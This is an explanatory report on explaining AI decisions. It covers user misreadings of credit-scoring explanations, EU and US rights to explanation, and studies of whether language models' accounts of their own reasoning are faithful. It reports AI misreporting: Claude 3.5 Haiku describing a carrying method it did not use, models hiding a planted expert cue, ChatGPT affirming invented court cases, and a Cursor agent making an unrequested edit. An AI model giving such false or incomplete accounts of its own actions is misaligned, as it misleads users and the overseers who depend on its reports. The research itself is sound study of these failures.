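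Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about a model that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. Given a chart of SHAP values, all nine could say which factors had mattered most. But four also used it to say what would happen if a factor increased, which the chart does not show. One reasoned that three factors had contributed negatively, so their values must be too low and should go up. The researchers call this confabulation, meaning a false account given without intent to deceive, usually to fill a gap. Here the person receiving the explanation was confabulating, and the scores in the chart could still have been accurate.

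More information did not reliably help. When participants saw three kinds of explanation side by side, they tended to stick with a favorite and use the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that responded to each question with the right kind of explanation did not solve the problem either, because it never told people why they could not answer the question from the chart in front of them.

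Explanation Navigator, which the researchers presented in September 2026, adds that missing step. When a user types a question, the system:

1. works out what the user wants to know;
2. checks whether the explanation on the screen can provide it, using a written description of that method's purpose, workings and limits;
3. if not, tells the user why not;
4. calculates and displays a different explanation that does answer the question.

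A language model interprets the questions and phrases the replies, while conventional programs compute the explanations. Fouilhé and colleagues' family-planning system works in much the same way.

Xuan and colleagues tested the system online with 316 people. About half worked with SHAP values and the rest with curves showing how the score changes as one factor varies. Participants explored two sample applicants, with or without the chatbot, and then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

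With SHAP values alone, people recognized 28.7 percent of those unanswerable questions. That rose to 49.7 percent for people whose chatbot only pointed out the limits of the chart, and to 65.7 percent for those with the full system. Accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 67.6 to 80.4 percent with the full system, so participants had not just learned to say "cannot tell" every time. But people with the full system still missed about a third of the unanswerable questions. The online study had no group that received the additional explanations without the warnings, so its results can't be used to determine how much each contributed.

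The improvement took time, as users of the full system spent about seven minutes with it and asked 12 questions on average. Across both chatbot groups, 77.5 percent of questions went beyond the displayed explanation. When that explanation used SHAP values, the most common of these questions were about what the applicant could change. The researchers had required at least five questions per applicant, which may have pushed people towards unusual ones.

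The system corrects how people read an explanation but does not check whether the explanation is faithful to the model. If the scores came from too small a sample, a user could read them correctly and still name the wrong factor.

### What the law requires

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal, or that they can request those reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. Official guidance suggests giving no more than four reasons. Factor scores suit this format, but the reasons an applicant receives depend on the scoring method. If the bank in the example reported two reasons, it would give the missed payments and the debt in collection using the "added alone" method, but the missed payments and the card balance using Shapley values.

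The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The company normally has a month to respond, much longer than a loan officer has with a customer at the desk. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) concerned how much the company must say. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which then failed to explain the assessment adequately.

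The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on the case on 27 February 2025. According to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used, and how. The algorithm alone is not concise or intelligible enough. According to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, a detailed description of every step would not satisfy the court either.

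Under the ruling, an explanation should therefore be both understandable and true to what happened. The court suggested it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. That is closer to a counterfactual than to a list of factor scores. In the example, the applicant would learn more from hearing what card balance, if any, would have brought the score to 50 than from the number −9.

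If a company objects that a full answer would reveal trade secrets, the Court of Justice of the European Union requires it to give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot deny access automatically whenever a trade secret is at stake.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision's main elements and the AI system's part in it. The organization that used the system, such as the lender, must provide the explanation, even if an employee based the decision on the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the system must be used for one of the high-risk purposes listed in Annex III. Evaluating people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, according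 to Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, although a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus has delayed many of the rules around it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it keeps the Act's general starting date. Its practical effect until December 2027 is uncertain, because the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk and those that require developers to give lenders the information they need to interpret a system's output. Until then, an applicant rejected by an automated system probably has a stronger case under the GDPR.

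## A language model asked how it added two numbers

A user can ask a language model how it reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it to answer in one word what 36 plus 59 is, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to get 9.

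The model gave this explanation in one more reply. It was short enough to read in seconds and described the method most people learn at school. The researchers could check it because they had tools for tracing how the model arrived at 95, and the trace showed a different method.

### Tracing the sum

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most of them have several unrelated functions. Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement model, a second network that imitates much of the original's computation using 30 million units called features. Few features are active at a time, and many respond to a recognizable concept. To see what a feature does in arithmetic, the researchers recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One feature was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9.

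An attribution graph is a diagram of how the features influenced each other, and the answer, on one particular prompt. The researchers build and test it in four steps:

1. They run the prompt through the replacement model and add correction terms wherever its activations differ from the original's. Nobody can interpret these terms, but their size indicates how much the features miss.
2. They calculate how strongly each active feature pushed later features and the answer up or down.
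3. They remove the weak connections and group similar features by hand.
4. They suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

For 36 + 59, the graph has two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other works out the last digit exactly, with features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 leading to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

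The estimate serves the same purpose as carrying does on paper. Someone who forgot to carry would add 3 and 5 to get 8 tens and answer 85, which is too far from the estimate of about 92. The model's explanation was partly right, since the model did combine the 6 with the 9, but it left out the estimate and included a carrying step that the graph does not contain. The researchers also traced the version of the question that came before the request for an explanation and found the same features.

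The last-digit feature was active in unexpected contexts, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year of publication, 1995, the model in effect adds 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature to get the last digit.

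It is harder to show that the model never carries. The researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The graphs also treat the model's attention, which moves information from one word to another, as given. The graph could therefore miss a carrying step, although the model would not need one to get 95.

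### Why the explanation can differ from the computation

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. Training adjusted the model's weights until its sums came out right, using whatever internal method worked. The model learned to explain addition from text in which people describe doing it on paper. Ordinary training does not reward explanations for matching the method the model used, though researchers have begun to train models to report on their own computations.

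Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues more generally that a request to explain an output starts another run of the same model. A true explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, weights or activations behind the output. If the model has no access to these while it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may change what the model writes, but does not solve the problem. Sarkar proposes calling such text an "exoplanation", because it stands outside the output it is about.

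The addition case fits this description well. By the second question, the model's context held the sum, the answer 95 and a request to say how it got there. A person who had seen only that text would probably have written much the same reply.

But Sarkar's argument depends heavily on its "if". While a model writes an explanation, its attention can draw on activations from earlier in the context, including those from the point where it produced the answer, so some information about the original computation is available. The model may not use that information, though, and it is difficult to find out whether it does.

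### When an explanation leaves out a known cause

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied this using questions where the cause of an answer was known. Four small language models answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a sentence saying that a domain expert had concluded that a particular option, always a wrong one, was correct. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22 percent. The models then had to explain their choices. In three of the four models, no more than 1.8 percent of the explanations attributed the answer to the expert, and in the fourth 6.4 percent did.

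There are two ways to read this omission. The model may have made up its reasons from the question and the answer alone, without using any information about the expert's influence. Or that information may have shaped the explanation without the model mentioning it, for instance by making the model argue more confidently. The transcripts could look identical in both cases, so reading more of them would not show which one happened.

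Eftekharizadeh therefore intervened in the activations. In one experiment, copying activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation changed which words were likely to come next. Activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option had nearly the same effect (0.189 against 0.194 on the paper's scale). The change hardly depended on what the expert had said, so it is weak evidence that the explanation uses the original computation.

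In another experiment, Eftekharizadeh edited a pattern in the activations that closely tracked which option the expert had named. In the model whose explanation this changed most, editing a pattern fitted to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the expert's choice, still produced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. One model passed this test on one measure, but the edits being compared differed in size, which may explain the result.

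Eftekharizadeh concludes that the explanations' use of the original cause is "not established", which leaves both readings open. The models were also small, with at most about 8 billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently. Users can therefore infer little when a model doesn't mention a cause. If the Cursor agent had never mentioned its internal guidance, the user could not have inferred that the guidance played no part in the edit.

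### A report that changes with the name of a tool

People also ask models about their state during a task, such as whether they are stuck or confident. Szeider (2026) tested such reports in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* by changing the wording around a task but not the model's situation. If a report describes the situation, it should stay the same when only the wording changes.

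GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 each had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new demand. Nobody told them that the task was impossible. With every tool call, they had to rate their state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). In some runs they could also use a tool that supposedly cleared their internal caches and returned them to a neutral state, but it only sent back a message that the reset was complete. The control runs instead offered a tool for checking the system's status.

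None of the 200 runs succeeded. Even so, the models' ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points right after they used the reset tool, with the smallest drop for GPT-5.1 (0.38) and the largest for Gemini (1.52). In one example, Claude went from "frustrated" to "cautiously optimistic". The status tool had smaller effects, from zero to 0.57 points, although for GPT-5.1 the difference between the tools was not statistically significant.

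The tool's description was enough to cause the drop, which averaged 1.29 points even when the tool's reply was neutral. Szeider also instructed the models to ignore such language and rate only their progress. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after a reset, Claude stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to tell.

Szeider offers two interpretations. The models may have written what fitted the story of a reset, without any corresponding internal change. Or the description may have changed their internal state, as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain, and they reported that change accurately. The experiment can't distinguish these. The models also did not know the task was impossible, so they had some reason to expect a reset to help, and a lower rating was not clearly a mistake. But a user who took "cautiously optimistic" to mean the work was going better would have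 been wrong under either interpretation.

### Fluent self-criticism after a wrong guess

A model can also explain its mistakes perceptively even when it is bad at the task. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each answer to its writer's age: 17, 28 or 45. The answers went against stereotype, as the 17-year-old had written the most formal one and the 45-year-old had written about ice hockey tickets. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the true ages and asked the model to explain its guesses.

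DeepSeek V4 was by far the most self-critical model. Of its 114 explanations, 68 contained a form of the word "stereotype" and 108 began by thanking the user. But when Lee gave the models the texts without background information, DeepSeek matched only 23 percent of them correctly, below the 33 percent expected from random guessing. Its accuracy was the lowest of the six models, though its average stated confidence was the highest, at 88 percent. Claude Fable 5 matched 94 percent correctly with an average confidence of 67 percent, and used the word "stereotype" in 18 of its 96 explanations.

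DeepSeek had more mistakes to explain than Claude, but that can't be the whole reason. GPT-4o did about as badly as DeepSeek, with 25 percent correct, but used the word in only 2 of 114 explanations.

DeepSeek's diagnosis may have been correct. In 38 of the 42 sessions without background information, it assigned the teenager's text to one of the adults, which is what we would expect if it took formal writing as a sign of age. But it gave the diagnosis only after learning the true ages, and anyone who compared these with its guesses could have said the same. Each session was separate, so DeepSeek never had a chance to apply the lesson. The study used only three texts and a keyword count, so it cannot show how common this pattern is. Still, it gives a reason not to place more trust in a model's judgment just because the model criticizes itself well.

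### What people ask each other for

Human explanations do not meet Sarkar's standard either. Sarkar acknowledges that people rarely explain their behavior by describing what happened in their brains, and that their explanations usually work well enough in everyday life. Sarkar adds that an effective explanation can justify something, or contrast it with an alternative, without describing the mechanism behind it.

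On this view, the model's answer about carrying the 1 was a good explanation of why 36 + 59 is 95, since every step is correct and the user can check each one. Its only failing is that it doesn't describe how the model got 95. Taken literally, "How did you get that?" is a question about how the model reached its answer, but people often use the same words when they want a justification.

Sarkar also sees value in justifications. If a system writes a spreadsheet formula from a plain-language request, an explanation of the formula helps most users more than an explanation of the language model. Sarkar objects to presenting a justification as an account of how the model produced its answer. In 2023, a lawyer in New York submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer had tried to verify them by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and available in legal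 databases. Sarkar suggests that a model asked for an explanation should reply that it cannot explain its own behavior, then offer arguments for and against its answer.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) repeats Sarkar's argument and makes a similar proposal. In medicine, for example, a model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. The paper also claims that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which seems too strong. A doctor can check an argument based on a patient's test results even if it played no part in the model's computation. An unfaithful explanation is dangerous when the decision depends on what actually caused the model's output. The Cursor user wanted to know what had caused an unrequested edit, and even an excellent argument for ripgrep would not have answered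 that.

People also give plausible but incorrect reasons for their choices, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977. In one of the experiments they described, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. The shoppers readily gave reasons, but none mentioned the pair's position. According to *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026), people can even give convincing reasons for a choice after an experimenter has secretly changed its outcome. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) treats Nisbett and Wilson's findings as confabulation by healthy people and suggests that language models may do something similar.

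*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) draws the same parallel between people and language models, but cautions against assuming that models think like humans. The parallel shows that people also give wrong accounts of their own reasoning, but it does not make such accounts any more reliable. It may be easier to tell when people are guessing. The physicians whom Clancey asked to justify their rules answered slowly and tentatively, whereas a language model can write a false account as fluently as a true one.

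### Predicting the model's next answer

If a model's explanations of itself contain real information about how it decides, they should help people predict what it will do. Counterfactual simulatability is the extent to which an explanation helps someone predict the model's answer to a changed question. In a test, the predictor, who can be a person or another model, sees a question and the model's answer, and predicts the model's answer to a related question. The tester compares how often the predictions are right with and without the explanation.

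Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this method to defend self-explanations. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to quit. In most of the tasks, the two questions in a pair differed in at most two facts, for instance the patient's age. Five language models acted as predictors. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

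normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 percent. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11 to 37 percent, so the explanations contained useful information.

To test whether this information was specific to the model, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The gain shrank in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with other models'. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

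That challenges the claim that self-explanations are only plausible text. But other models' explanations provided around nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit came from sensible reasoning about the task. The remaining tenth need not come from access to the original computation. A model that reconstructs its reasons from the answer alone may still weigh the facts in its usual way, which would let it describe its own habits better than another model could. The researchers also varied whether the model explained itself before or after answering, so not all of the explanations were after the fact.

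Some explanations were misleading. For 5 to 15 percent of them, depending on the model, all five predictors made a wrong prediction. GPT-5.2, for example, was given a scenario in which a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

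A false account can also pass this kind of test. Someone who believes that Claude 3.5 Haiku carries the 1 will correctly predict its answer to 47 + 38, because the model's actual method, which combines an estimate with an exact last digit, gives the same result. The two accounts would lead to different predictions only for sums that the model's method gets wrong and the schoolbook method gets right.

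Some kinds of explanation help predict a model's answers much more than others. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) tested three models on 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same passage of text. GPT-5-mini predicted each model's answer to the second question, with or without an explanation of its first answer. Explanations that the models wrote after answering raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points. Naming the sentence that had most influenced the first answer, which a separate program identified by probing, raised it by 10 to 17 points. The reasoning text that models wrote before answering raised it most, by 18 to 24 points. Much of this last gain came from information about the passage, since one model's reasoning text also helped predict the other models' answers.

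All of these predictors were language models, and people may benefit less. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy was 61.4 percent without explanations and 63.4 percent with them. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some explanations led people to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

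## Language models trained to report on their own computations

Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added by carrying the 1 when it used a different method, and nothing in ordinary training had pushed it to describe its method accurately. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried training a model to give accurate descriptions. They asked questions about a model's computation, found the correct answers by experiment, and trained a copy of the model to give those answers.

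### Three questions with answers that researchers can compute

The hard part is getting correct answers to train on. Li and colleagues therefore chose three questions that existing research methods can already answer, though slowly:

1. What does this feature respond to? A feature is again a pattern in the activations, for instance one that responds to city names. The answers came from Neuronpedia, a public database of feature descriptions that a language model wrote after seeing the texts that activate each feature most. To ask about a feature, the researchers inserted its numbers into the question where a word would normally go.
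2. What would swapping these activations do? Given "Paris is the capital of", the model answers France. The researchers copied some activations from a run on "Rome is the capital of" into the Paris run, and recorded whether the answer changed, for instance to Italy.
3. Did this part of the input matter? The model answered multiple-choice questions followed by a hint such as "The answer is B". The researchers deleted the hint and recorded whether the answer changed.

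For the second and third questions, the trained copy had to predict both whether the output would change and what the new output would be. The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, small open models from Meta and Alibaba:

| Question | Model described | Trained on itself | Other model trained on it | No training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Llama | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Swapped activations | Qwen | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
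| Deleted hint | Qwen | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

For the feature scores, another language model rated similarity to the Neuronpedia description out of 100, and the ratings were averaged. The other scores are the percentage of predictions that were right in every detail.

Training made a large difference, especially for hints. Deleting the hint changed Qwen's answer in about half the cases, but the untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6 percent. It usually failed to report the hint's influence, much as the small models rarely mentioned the expert's opinion when they explained their choices.

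The feature scores probably understate the trained model's accuracy. When Li and colleagues inspected 100 of the model's descriptions with the lowest rating, only about 27 were plain mistakes by the model, and in about 43 the description in the Neuronpedia database was poor. For example, one feature responded to phrases like "rather than". Neuronpedia described it as technical terms about computing, while the trained model correctly described it as phrases that express contrasts. But the training data also contained these errors, so the model was partly learning from wrong answers.

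### Does a model have an advantage in explaining itself?

The privileged access hypothesis holds that a model trained to explain its own computations will explain them more accurately than another model trained to explain them. The table supports this: the model explaining itself scored 6 points higher on features, 10 on swapped activations and 25 on hints. When the models explained Llama's computations, Llama scored about 7 points higher than Qwen on both swapped activations and hints.

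The comparison becomes more informative with several explainers. Li and colleagues trained five models to describe Llama-3.1-8B's features, and measured how closely the other four models' features were active in the same places as Llama's:

| Explainer | Similarity to Llama-3.1-8B | Rating on new features | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | same model | 76.2 | 49.7 |
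| Llama-3-8B | 94% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 89% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The last column shows how well the explainers described complete activations, which they had not been trained on. A second model read each description and predicted where the pattern would be active. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the pattern's real activity, multiplied by 100.

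Llama-3-8B, an earlier release, described Llama-3.1-8B about as well as the model described itself. The 70B model did worse, despite being far larger. It needed an extra layer to convert the smaller model's numbers into its own format, and when that layer started from random values, the 70B model's scores fell to 63.9 and 12.6. So the advantage seems to come from a shared internal format, which a closely related model also has, and it doesn't require any special ability to introspect. The advantage is still useful because it reduces the amount of training data needed. After training on 0.8 percent of the features, Llama reached 71 to 89 percent of its final scores, depending on the measure, compared with 24 to 66 percent for Qwen.

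For swapped activations, leaving the activations out of the question lowered Qwen's score for explaining itself only from 64.0 to 59.9, still above Llama's 54.1 with the activations included. The sentence and the position of the swap were therefore enough to guess the result most of the time. The question about hints never included activations. A copy of Qwen can presumably estimate what Qwen would answer without the hint by working through the question itself, whereas Llama would have to know where Qwen tends to go wrong. Such self-simulation could be useful to someone asking about an output, but it predicts a new run rather than recalling the old one.

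Other evidence on privileged access is mixed. The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for models' own explanations also appeared in the Gemma 3 family, which writes no reasoning text before answering, so it can't come only from reading that text. But the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that, in work by Song and colleagues, models guessed their own temperature no better than they guessed another model's. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words.

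### Keeping explanations current as the model changes

Li and colleagues trained a copy of a model to explain the original, which they left unchanged. But training also changes the copy's behaviour, so the copy may learn to explain how it behaved before training rather than how it behaves now. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that researchers therefore cannot prepare the correct answers once and reuse them. The training method in that paper raised the correlation between the influence a model predicted for a factor and its actual influence from near zero to over 0.66.

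Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that, under some conditions, a model trained on fixed explanations of its original behaviour can learn to explain its changed behaviour. They added a second training goal that kept the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones, though the answers still changed a little. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79 percent of the time for hints, 82 percent for moral judgments of Reddit stories and 63 percent for refusals of requests. Without the second goal, explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

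Guo and colleagues also copied activations between runs. They found that changes that shifted the model's answer shifted its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 without the second goal. This is stronger evidence of a link than Eftekharizadeh found in models without such training. But self-simulation could also produce this result, because the request for an explanation included the original question and the model may have been answering it again.

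### Reporting the weights behind a choice

A hint either changes an answer or doesn't, but many decisions depend on several factors at once. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could say how much each factor counted. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as a "Macbeth" who chooses between condos. Each choice involved two options with five attributes, and the decision-maker picked the one with the higher total:

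score = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + w₃o₃ + w₄o₄ + w₅o₅

Here o₁ to o₅ are the option's values on the five attributes, adjusted to a common scale, and w₁ to w₅ are random weights between −100 and 100, so common sense doesn't help in guessing them. For example, a large negative weight on ceiling height means that Macbeth prefers low ceilings.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing them the weights behind those choices. They calculated the weights each model was using from thousands of its new choices. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it would weigh each attribute. The correlation between the reported and calculated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the same models without the training on choices.

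Next, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to give correct reports for half the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also raised the correlations for preferences the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. These results are close to the best the researchers know of for people, about 0.80, but a correlation of 0.74 still leaves about 45 percent of the variation in the weights unexplained.

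Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected, because learning to make certain choices may also have taught the models to describe those choices without drawing on the process of choosing. The models reported their weights without first stating a decision, so they could not infer the weights from it. By contrast, a user who asks "why did you do that?" is asking about a decision the model has already made.

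### Inserting a concept and asking whether the model notices

Researchers can test more directly whether a report depends on activations by changing the activations. Lindsey (2026) did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* with a technique called concept injection. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations for the request "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted the average activations for other words. Adding the difference to the model's activations during a different conversation inserts the concept without changing the text. Lindsey told the model in the prompt that researchers could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one.

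A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the word and then named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect anything. Injection also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards yes probably doesn't explain its successes.

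In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Even successful reports contained details that nobody could check, such as a thought seeming "overly intense", and Lindsey warns that these may be confabulated. The model also did much worse when Lindsey did not explain the set-up and only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual. In that case, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept.

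Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to what a user asks. Lindsey placed the word "bread" in the model's previous reply, where it made no sense, and asked the model about it. The model said it was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account of an earlier output therefore depended partly on the earlier activations. Sarkar's argument assumes that a model has no access to these activations, which was false at least in this experiment. The experiment shows only that a model can register whether a word fits what came before, not that it can recover the reasons for an edit.

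Several groups have since repeated concept injection in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the effect in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found no false alarms with the standard prompt, and traced the ability to a late stage of training in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Before this training, Google's Gemma 3 claimed to detect a thought about 40 percent of the time, whether or not one had been injected. Adding one small trained component to the finished model raised detection by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms, so Lindsey's 20 percent is not an upper limit.

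It is less clear what the models detect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two very large open models. One of them, Qwen3-235B, reported an injection in up to 54 percent of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14 percent. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75 percent were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then makes up what it is. The model also gave some absurd answers under injection. At one setting, it claimed in 29 percent of trials to feel as though it had hands, though it claimed to detect a thought more often.

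Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models detect injected thoughts at all. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations unchanged. Two open models that had passed Lindsey's version of the test often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered "manipulation of the text" as a third answer, the models still couldn't distinguish manipulated text from injected thoughts. A general sensitivity to anything irregular would explain both results. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude's internals, and they do not conclude that models are incapable of introspection. In one of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could copy a sentence correctly while naming a concept injected over it, which suggests that they keep text and injected concepts at least partly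 separate.

### Training descriptions and behaviour to agree

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose making agreement between a model's descriptions and its behaviour a general goal of training. Suppose a model says that it would refuse one request but answer another. A program can submit both requests and check. In its simplest form, the proposal is to maximize:

L + λ × (average of φ)

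L measures how well the model does on its ordinary training. φ is 0 when the description and the behaviour agree and −1 when they don't, and λ sets how much weight that agreement gets. Nobody has to write the correct explanation in advance.

Training can make a model's description of itself match its behaviour by changing either one. *Self-CTRL* (2026) tried both. Changing the descriptions made models' stated rules better at predicting which requests they refused, while changing the behaviour made responses follow the stated rules more closely. Only changing the description helps someone who asks about a past action. If the Cursor agent said that it edits documentation only on request, training its behaviour could make that true of later edits, but it would still be false of the ripgrep edit.

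A model can be consistent but useless. For example, a model that refused every request and accurately reported that it does so would score perfectly. Pres and colleagues recognize this risk and would keep ordinary helpfulness training alongside training for consistency. They also accept that consistency could make models too rigid, and cite an experiment in which it made a model's flattery of users worse. Another objection is that someone must still define φ for every case. Pres and colleagues reply that checking whether two answers agree is easier than writing the right answer, and that language models can do much of the checking.

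A more basic limit is that a false account of the mechanism, such as a model's claim that it added two numbers by carrying the 1, can still fit the model's behaviour. To correct such an account, the training would need target answers based on the model's internals, as in Li and colleagues' experiments with swapped activations.

### What this offers a user in the middle of a task

Once a model has had this training, an explanation takes one more model call. The Cursor user could ask whether the agent would still have changed "grep" to "ripgrep" without its guidance about tools, and get an answer in seconds. But even the best score above, 83.4 percent, means that about one answer in six was wrong, and that was on multiple-choice questions with only one obvious possible cause. The user would not be able to tell from an answer alone whether it was wrong.

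Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied models in conditions closer to ordinary use. Their system searches a model's responses to real users' prompts for surprising behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt and runs it again, collecting 30 responses to each version. In one case, Gemma 3 had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min), and it gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

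The researchers used thousands of such results to train models to predict, as the next turn in the same conversation, whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Their predictions improved on new cases, on prompts from a different source and on questions with hints. Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that the improvement depends on privileged access, but this makes little difference to a user if the prediction is right.

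Training models to answer an open "why?" gave weaker and mixed results. This is a serious limitation, because a yes-or-no prediction helps only a user who already suspects the cause. The Cursor user didn't know what the hidden guidance contained, so could not have asked about a particular line. Karvonen and colleagues also cite earlier work by Hase and Potts, whose method gained 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but only 2 on general benchmark questions.

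The training data also favours questions that are easy to test. Researchers can delete a hint from a multiple-choice question and ask it again. Testing why an agent made an edit is harder, because the edit may follow hundreds of steps, and repeating them means restoring every file to its earlier state and allowing for chance differences between runs. Researchers will therefore have fewer correct answers to train on for the long tasks in which people most need an explanation.

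When a test is possible, running it is more reliable than asking the model to predict the result. One of Karvonen and colleagues' investigations runs 5 to 15 experiments and costs about $1 to $2 in model fees. Li and colleagues also recommend checking explanations from models trained to give them against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. The Cursor user could reasonably rely on a quick prediction when deciding whether to undo a changed word, but not when deciding whether to let the agent configure servers unsupervised.

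## The reasoning text a model writes before it answers

Reasoning text that a model writes before its answer can influence that answer, unlike an explanation written afterward, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1. The reasoning text also already exists when the user asks why the model gave that answer.

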